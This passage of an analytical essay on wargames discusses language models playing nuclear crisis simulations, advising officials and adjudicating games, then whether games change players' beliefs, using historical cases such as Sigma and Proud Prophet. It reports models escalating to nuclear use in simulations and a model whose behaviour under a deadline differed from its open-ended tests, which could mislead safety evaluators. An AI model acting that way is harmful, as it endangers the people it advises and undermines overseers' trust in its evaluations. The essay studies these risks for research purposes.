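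A proposed experiment would use one model, one scenario and a few hundred runs. It would separately vary whether the model sets its own goal or receives one, and whether it picks from a menu or writes freely. With 75 runs of each of the four combinations, researchers would compare 150 runs in which the model received a goal with 150 in which it set its own. That would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 16 percentage points in the rate of nuclear use. If nuclear use rose only when the model received a goal, Payne's and Rivera's results would largely reflect the design of their games.

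The experiment would not test the effect of the training text, because the model playing all four versions would have been trained on the same text. To test that effect, researchers could take a model with published weights and further train one copy on writings about de-escalation and a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. Both copies would then play all four versions.

The two explanations can also both be right. The training text presumably stayed the same between League and Dawson's second and third versions, so it can't alone explain why the models turned to nuclear weapons only in the third. It may explain why a model with orders to settle a border dispute reaches for those weapons instead of sanctions or a court. Nor can objectives explain everything. In Rivera's simulation, the finished GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, while the unfinished version used them in 7 percent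 of its actions under nearly the same prompts. Some of that gap may be plain incoherence, since the unfinished version also had no training in following instructions, but the last stage of training clearly matters. Payne suspects that this stage is what made GPT-5.2 so restrained without a deadline. (Panda and Reddie describe his hypothesis the other way round, as saying that such training produces escalation.)

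Researchers would need to take the same care with objectives in a game about an AI race. Under the rules of *Intelligence Rising*, human players in effect win by building the most advanced AI first. If researchers give models that goal and the models race, the result mostly shows that they follow instructions, so runs without a stated goal would reveal more.

### Can a model stand in for a leader?

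Panda and Reddie argue that using games between models to learn how people would fight a nuclear war is a category error. They define a wargame as a way to study human judgement, and a game between models provides data about models. The evidence mostly supports them. Officials chose not to launch in the Cold War games that Pauly examined, while Payne's models seldom hesitated. However, the scenarios and rules differed too much for a direct comparison.

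The similar behavior of pacifists and sociopaths in Lamparth's study is a bigger problem for anyone who wants models to stand in for people. Who leads a country may matter a great deal in a crisis, and a simulation can't show this if the leader's character makes no difference in it. The same fault would be serious in the AI Futures Project's planned online exercise, where models are to play most of the characters, because a cautious president and a reckless one might act alike. The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, so designers should repeat the test with newer models before relying on them.

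Models are also trained on accounts of how history turned out. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. League and Dawson call this reciting instead of reasoning, and propose changing a historical scenario step by step to find out when a model stops following the record. A crisis over AGI has no historical record to repeat, but a model could still copy the most similar story in its training data, such as the Cuban missile crisis or a film about a rogue computer.

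The language of the prompt may matter too. League and Dawson cite work in *Nature* by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who found that when users write in the language of a country with tight control of the press, models give answers friendlier to its government. The finding isn't about strategy, but a model may also play China's leader differently in Chinese than in English, and researchers could easily test this.

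Using a model to explore possibilities, a more modest aim than prediction, avoids most of these problems. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, states this aim. It describes giving a model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human exercises, then playing out a crisis over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. If the model suggests a possibility that the analyst had missed, it doesn't matter how often the model takes that path or whether it reasons as a president would. However, models trained on the same texts may miss the same possibilities, so a hundred runs may produce fewer new ideas than a few people from different professions.

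### What the games show about models as advisers

League and Dawson argue that AI systems are worth studying in wargames for their own sake, because future leaders will probably make decisions with their help. The objection that models are poor stand-ins for human players doesn't apply to such games, since the model itself is being studied. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends these tests beyond escalation to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

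Payne's results may not apply to a model that advises real officials. His models acted as heads of state with fixed personalities, and a model that plays an ambitious premier may give different advice when an official asks it for options. A defence ministry would write its own instructions and probably use a stronger model. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) notes that Payne didn't use the companies' top versions. Payne says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he expects newer versions to replace his models soon.

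His results show how a safety test could mislead. An evaluator who saw only GPT-5.2's open-ended games would have judged it too cautious and would not have expected the way it played under a deadline. Tests of an AI adviser should therefore vary the time pressure and the stakes as well as the opponent.

Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If an adviser recommends a nuclear strike without good reason in one out of 1,000 crisis consultations, a hundred test runs would miss the fault about 90 percent of the time, but it would have a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 real ones. Rivera and colleagues suggest rerunning a game many times from just before an escalation, which concentrates the runs where they are most informative.

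An adviser also affects a decision only through the person it advises. Rautenbach, in *Play to Prevent*, worries that people who use decision-support systems become complacent and defer to the machine. A game between models can't measure this. Researchers could recruit many expert teams, give half of them a model to consult and the other half a human analyst, and present every team with the same crisis. If the researchers instructed some of the models to argue for a strike, they could see how often teams noticed the bad advice and rejected it.

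### Models as umpires and analysts

Panda and Reddie see more promise in models that help human players. A model could draft injects, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, or search a scenario for contradictions before the session. During play it could help the umpires judge whether an unusual move is plausible, which is the task with the most influence on what happens in a game.

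AI does all the adjudication in some games on Providence, an online platform from the company ExpertTheory. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* is a player's account of one, *The Great Panic*, based on Max Brooks's zombie novel *World War Z*. The reviewer played the United States and came second to Russia's player.

Players negotiate, then write their actions in ordinary prose. In the first turn, the reviewer offered American states a $3 trillion stimulus if they accepted federal control of quarantines, and sent the president on a popular podcast to fight disinformation. He also proposed a joint task force to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which no player represented. The next turn's briefing included invented newspaper stories in which the stimulus plan had run into trouble and ASEAN had agreed to the task force. He then cracked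 down on uncooperative governors and made a similar proposal to the African Union, which also agreed.

The system evidently handled moves that no fixed rulebook would cover, and it worked their consequences into a detailed news feed. A human umpire would struggle to write a dozen newspaper headlines between turns. It is harder to tell whether the rulings were good. Two organisations accepted two offers, which might be realistic or might mean that the system tends to approve players' proposals. The reviewer had played the same game before with human adjudication and Brooks as guest referee, but one person's two sessions, with different players and moves, aren't enough to judge the rulings.

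Organisers could test an AI umpire without holding a game. They could submit the same action 50 times to see how much the rulings vary, then reword it more plainly or more persuasively. If the more persuasive version succeeds more often, the game partly measures writing skill. They could also ask several experienced facilitators to rule on the same actions. Human facilitators disagree with one another too, so an AI umpire would be doing fairly well if it disagreed with them no more than they did among themselves. But if every run used the same AI umpire, its mistakes would affect all of them, whereas a mistake that only one facilitator makes becomes noticeable when another takes over.

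After a game, models can search hundreds of pages of notes. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to find patterns across teams and moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. People would then interpret what the models flag. RAND's AI summaries of its notes are an early example. Errors here are easier to correct than in adjudication, where a bad ruling changes what the players do afterwards.

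## Whether games change beliefs and decisions

Human players are supposed to learn something lasting from a game, unlike language models, which retain nothing once it ends. Many organisers care more about what players learn than about anything in the after-action report. Whether a game influences its players is a separate question from how realistic it is, because an inaccurate game can change a minister's mind and an accurate one can leave everyone unmoved.

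### Four effects, and the one organisers usually report

Players may enjoy a game, learn facts from it, or change their beliefs because of it, and an institution may act differently afterwards. None of these guarantees any of the others. An energy minister might leave a blackout exercise knowing how long a power grid takes to restart, but think a blackout no more likely than before. Or she might think it much more likely, but fail to get money for spare transformers.

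| Effect | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Ratings and comments after play | Players are polite to their hosts |
| Knowledge | The same factual questions before and after | The briefing may have taught a wrong figure |
| Changed belief | Probability estimates before, just after and months later, compared with those of people who didn't play | Players may guess which answer the organisers want |
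| Changed action | Plans, budgets and orders, compared with what the institution was already going to do | Officials may credit the game with a decision they had already made |

Organisers mostly report that participants enjoyed the games, often by quoting one who praised them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an AI crisis exercise at a symposium in Washington. One participant said that governments had no plan for any of these contingencies, which a player can't learn from such an exercise, and that such workshops were "so valuable". The Institute concludes that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for AI-driven threats, but it gives no figures for what participants knew or believed before or after the exercise.

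Measuring a game's effect on beliefs requires a comparison group because people also change their answers for other reasons. If players' average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises by 12 percentage points, and the average estimate among people who spent the same afternoon at a lecture on AI rises by 9, the game raised estimates by only 3 points more than the lecture did.

### What is known about Intelligence Rising's players

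The designers of *Intelligence Rising* set out to change what players believe about AI. CSER says the team evaluates sessions through surveys before and after play, observation during the game and the facilitator's assessment. It promised academic publications "shortly". In October 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote that an evaluation of the game's impact on participants, led by Lara Mani, was forthcoming. Their own paper relies on what facilitators remember, not on surveys of players.

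The facilitators believe the game has effectively exposed players to the complexity and uncertainty of governing AI. They noticed that players were often more engaged and creative in person than online, where email distracted them. They also saw players arrive knowing more about AI risk over the years, but this change came from who attended or what they had learned from the news, not from the game.

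The people who ran these games say much more about their own beliefs. They became considerably more worried about the consequences of an AI race, particularly direct military conflict. They also grew more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and they report swinging between optimism and pessimism about the outcome. These are real changes of belief, but ChatGPT came out midway through the four years of games, and they say the speed of actual AI progress affected them too. What they learned from the games also came partly from rules they had written themselves.

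Players may have had less room to change their beliefs. At least 39 of the 43 runs included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to, and someone who already considers an AI catastrophe likely can't become much more convinced. To test this, a survey would have to report results separately for players who were sceptical beforehand.

### World Climate, with surveys before and after

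Much better data exist for World Climate, a game in which players represent countries or blocs in UN climate negotiations and try to keep warming well below 2°C. They announce cuts in emissions, and the facilitator enters these into C-ROADS, a computer model that calculates the resulting warming in about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first round of pledges always falls short, often leading to about 3.3°C of warming, so the players negotiate again.

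In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018), Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues studied 39 sessions with 2,042 participants in eight countries. Participants ranged from schoolchildren to business executives, and sessions lasted one and a half to three hours. Participants answered surveys shortly before and after their session.

The share of players who understood the human role in climate change rose from 74 to 85 percent, and the share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33 to 50 percent. The researchers reported the other results as Cohen's *d*, which is the average change divided by the spread of the answers. A value of 0.3 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The players' sense of urgency rose by 0.38, their hope by 0.20 and their intention to act by 0.28. If the answers follow a bell curve, 0.38 means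 the average player felt more urgency after the game than about 65 percent of players had felt before it.

The researchers expected knowledge alone to have little effect, and the results supported this. Players whose sense of urgency rose also tended to become more willing to learn and act, but players whose knowledge rose did not. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, a group more inclined to deny climate change, changed at least as much as supporters of regulation.

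The study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the game from the effects of the facilitator's introductory talk or of answering the same questions twice. Only 42 percent of the participants provided a usable pair of surveys. If the others learned nothing, the gain in understanding how carbon dioxide builds up would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 7 across all participants. The researchers checked whether people's choices to attend or to answer had biased the results, but they could not check the missing answers. The second survey came within days and asked about players' intentions rather than their actions. Some of the researchers ran sessions themselves, which may have encouraged players to give the hoped-for answers.

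A waiting list could supply the missing comparison with little extra work. Organisers would survey every group twice, a few days apart, and randomly assign half the groups to play between the surveys and the other half to play after both. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.38, they would need about 110 players in each half if all answered independently. But players in the same session influence each other, so with ten players per session and a correlation of 0.1 between their answers, each half would need about 210 players, or 21 sessions. That makes 42 sessions in total, and the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* ran 43.

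We would learn less from even a perfect trial of an AI game than from one of World Climate. World Climate's model, C-ROADS, closely reproduces climate records back to 1850, so players whose answers move towards its results are probably moving towards the truth. Nobody has a comparable record of AI races. A trial could show that players now expect AGI five years sooner, but not whether their new estimate is more accurate.

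### The Sigma games, which warned about Vietnam

World Climate's surveys measure nothing beyond what individuals intend to do. The best-documented effects of games on institutions come from Cold War games played by people with real power.

The Pentagon's Joint Staff ran the Sigma games on Vietnam between 1962 and 1967. The Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964) comes from an April 1964 game in which three teams of about 15 people made two moves each and umpires used their own judgment to decide the results. Earle Wheeler, then head of the US Army, led the team playing North Vietnam in a 1964 game. In the press report *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, former State Department official Robert H. Johnson recalled that North Vietnam answered American bombing by sending more troops south, and that the game ended with the Americans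 still bombing and the situation in South Vietnam worse than ever.

Schneider and Ganz (2024) find in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that the same warning recurred throughout the series, although the scenarios, rules and players changed. The 1962 game had already ended with the conclusion that American troops sent into such a war would be there "for some time". Later games indicated that bombing would not break North Vietnam and that American public opinion would matter a great deal.

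These warnings came before the events, which makes them better evidence of foresight than a prediction that somebody notices afterwards. But the Joint Staff ran the whole series, so the games were not independent, and people remember them because the war went badly. To judge how much trust they deserved in 1964, we would need to know how many other Pentagon games had warned of disasters that never came. The Hoover Institution also says that the games correctly predicted the dates of the bombing campaign and of the Marines' landing at Da Nang. That is less impressive than the warning about bombing, because the scenario's writer may have chosen the dates.

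The games changed some minds. John McCone, the director of the CIA, and George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, both recorded that the games had lowered their confidence in bombing. In 1964, Ball asked the secretary of state why the government was considering air attacks after a game that had "demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". But General Curtis LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, thought they gave too much weight to emotions and too little to calculations of damage. McGeorge Bundy, the national security advisor, dismissed them too. Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson.

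The games may have failed for reasons other than the president not hearing about them. He could have learned of them in a conversation that left no record, or heard the same warning elsewhere, since the 1964 game was part of a larger study that also predicted growing opposition at home. He and most of his advisers also considered the loss of South Vietnam unthinkable. An official who would support bombing as long as it had a 20 percent chance of working could lower his estimate from 60 to 30 percent because of a game, a large change in belief, and still vote to bomb.

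Publicity may not solve this problem either. Schneider and Ganz compare the secret Sigma games with recent games about a war over Taiwan, which newspapers and television have covered and members of Congress have played. The Taiwan games indicated that the United States would run short of munitions, but Schneider and Ganz write that it had not increased its stocks by September 2024. Pandemic planners had a similar experience before COVID-19.

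### Proud Prophet, which is said to have changed nuclear strategy

Proud Prophet, held in 1983, reached an audience that the Sigma games had not. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's secretary of defense, and General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, secretly made the American side's main decisions through stand-ins. Thomas Schelling proposed the game and led the umpires. It used real war plans, involved several hundred people and ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks.

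Jones (2026), a former Pentagon official writing for the US Army War College, describes how the game unfolded. Soviet forces attacked West Germany and began to break through, so Weinberger ordered a limited strike with small nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with limited nuclear strikes of its own. Both sides used a hotline to explain that their strikes were limited, but neither believed the other. The strikes grew until Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack, and half a billion people died in the game.

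The claim that this changed American policy comes largely from Paul Bracken, who attended as the game's chronicler. In his account, Weinberger and Vessey immediately rejected many ideas as irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. They dropped early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles arrived. This is plausible because the men who had seen the ideas fail had the authority to reject them, whereas after the Sigma games somebody who believed the results still had to persuade McNamara.

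The main accounts of the game come from Bracken, from Phillip Karber, who helped create and run it, and from a *New York Times* article by William Langewiesche. Bracken and Karber both have reason to remember the game as important. The version of the after-action report that the Pentagon released is heavily redacted and doesn't include the findings.

The official guidance also gives some reason to doubt the claim. In 1981, Reagan signed a directive on fighting a long nuclear war. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), earlier administrations, including Reagan's, had revised it, but President Clinton's 1997 directive was the first to rewrite it completely. The Arms Control Association's *Clinton Issues New Guidelines on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Doctrine* gives a different reason for the 1997 change, which is that the country's top general had told Clinton the military could not shrink its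 arsenal to the planned 2,000 to 2,500 warheads and still do what the 1981 guidance required. Proud Prophet may have changed how Weinberger would have acted in a crisis without changing this document, but that kind of influence is very hard to check.

Other events could also explain a change in Reagan's administration. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* calls him one of the most "nuclear-averse" presidents of the Cold War and dates his first full briefing on the war plans to February 1982, more than a year before Proud Prophet. The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* points to a television film about nuclear war and to Able Archer, a NATO exercise that Soviet leaders almost mistook for preparation for a real attack. Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, before the game began, although some accounts credit the game with turning attention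 to missile defence. A memo from the months after the game that cited it as the reason for dropping a nuclear option would be much better evidence than anything now public.

American planners had assumed that the Soviet side would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but in the game it did not. Americans played the Soviet side, however, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them, so the game could not show Weinberger how leaders in Moscow would have responded. It did show that one group of Americans could misread another group's signals, which is a good reason to distrust a strategy that depends on signals.

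### The objection that games persuade beyond their evidence

Weinberger may well have drawn the right conclusion. The worry is that he would have been just as convinced by a game with false assumptions. In general form, the objection runs as follows:

1. A vivid game can persuade its players whether or not its assumptions are true.
2. People who fear a catastrophe are the most likely to spend months designing a game about it.
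3. They tend to choose scenarios and rules under which the catastrophe happens.
4. Players therefore come away more afraid, even if the catastrophe is unlikely.

If 80 percent of players leave an AI game more worried whether its assumptions are right or wrong, a minister's colleagues can't learn anything about AI from the fact that she became more worried after playing.

World Climate partly supports the first step. Players' willingness to act rose with their sense of urgency, not their knowledge, and a game with bad science could presumably create urgency too. The Sigma games are evidence against it, because they turned out to be largely right but did not sway LeMay, Bundy or McNamara. Games may persuade people most easily when the message fits what they already think. That would be a concern for AI games, whose players often come from circles already worried about AI.

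The second and third steps describe a real tendency. In 1983 a group called Ground Zero published *Firebreaks*, a game about the events leading to a possible nuclear war, to teach people how to prevent one. More than 7,000 groups played it. The designers of *Intelligence Rising* likewise built fast progress and slow governments into their game. But organisers can also be biased towards good news. The controllers of Millennium Challenge, for example, restricted the enemy team after it had sunk the American fleet.

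It is also reasonable to choose a scenario that ends badly when the purpose is preparation, just as a fire drill assumes a fire without implying that fires are common. But players make a mistake if they treat the game's ending as an estimate of how likely that outcome is. Organisers can discourage this by asking players to estimate the probability before and after the game, and by asking anyone whose estimate rose which fact or argument changed it.

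### How well the replies work

Organisers often reply that they disclose their assumptions in the debrief, as Avin and colleagues did with their sped-up timeline. By then, players have spent four hours playing under those assumptions. Facilitators could test whether the timing matters by reading out the assumptions before play in half the sessions and afterwards in the other half, then comparing players' beliefs. World Climate goes further than disclosure, because users of its C-ROADS simulator can change disputed assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to emissions, and see what happens. Players of an AI game could similarly replay the last turn with slower technical progress.

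Using rival design teams would be a stronger safeguard. A team worried about AI and a sceptical team could each write a game on the same question, and organisers could randomly assign players to one of the two. If the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe started at 30 percent, then rose to 45 after one game and fell to 20 after the other, the 25-point gap would measure how much the design alone can change players' estimates. The sceptical team would be hard to find, because people who think a catastrophe is unlikely have less reason to spend a year on a game about it.

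Others point to games with good endings. *Intelligence Rising* has such endings, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues say almost always require coordination between rivals. World Climate's players can improve on a failed first attempt, which may be one reason their hope rose along with their urgency. Good endings help against despair, but they also depend on the game's rules. Players who save the world through a treaty have learned that treaties work in that game, and could become overconfident about real ones.

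Finally, players can challenge the adjudication. This works best when they know something the umpires don't, but people are much quicker to look for faults in a result they dislike. LeMay's complaint about airpower may have been sincere, but it also protected the air force's preferred strategy. Organisers could ask players to write down objections to the rules before the first move, when nobody knows whom the rules will favour. An objection raised only after a player has lost may still be right, but somebody should check it against evidence from outside the game before accepting it.
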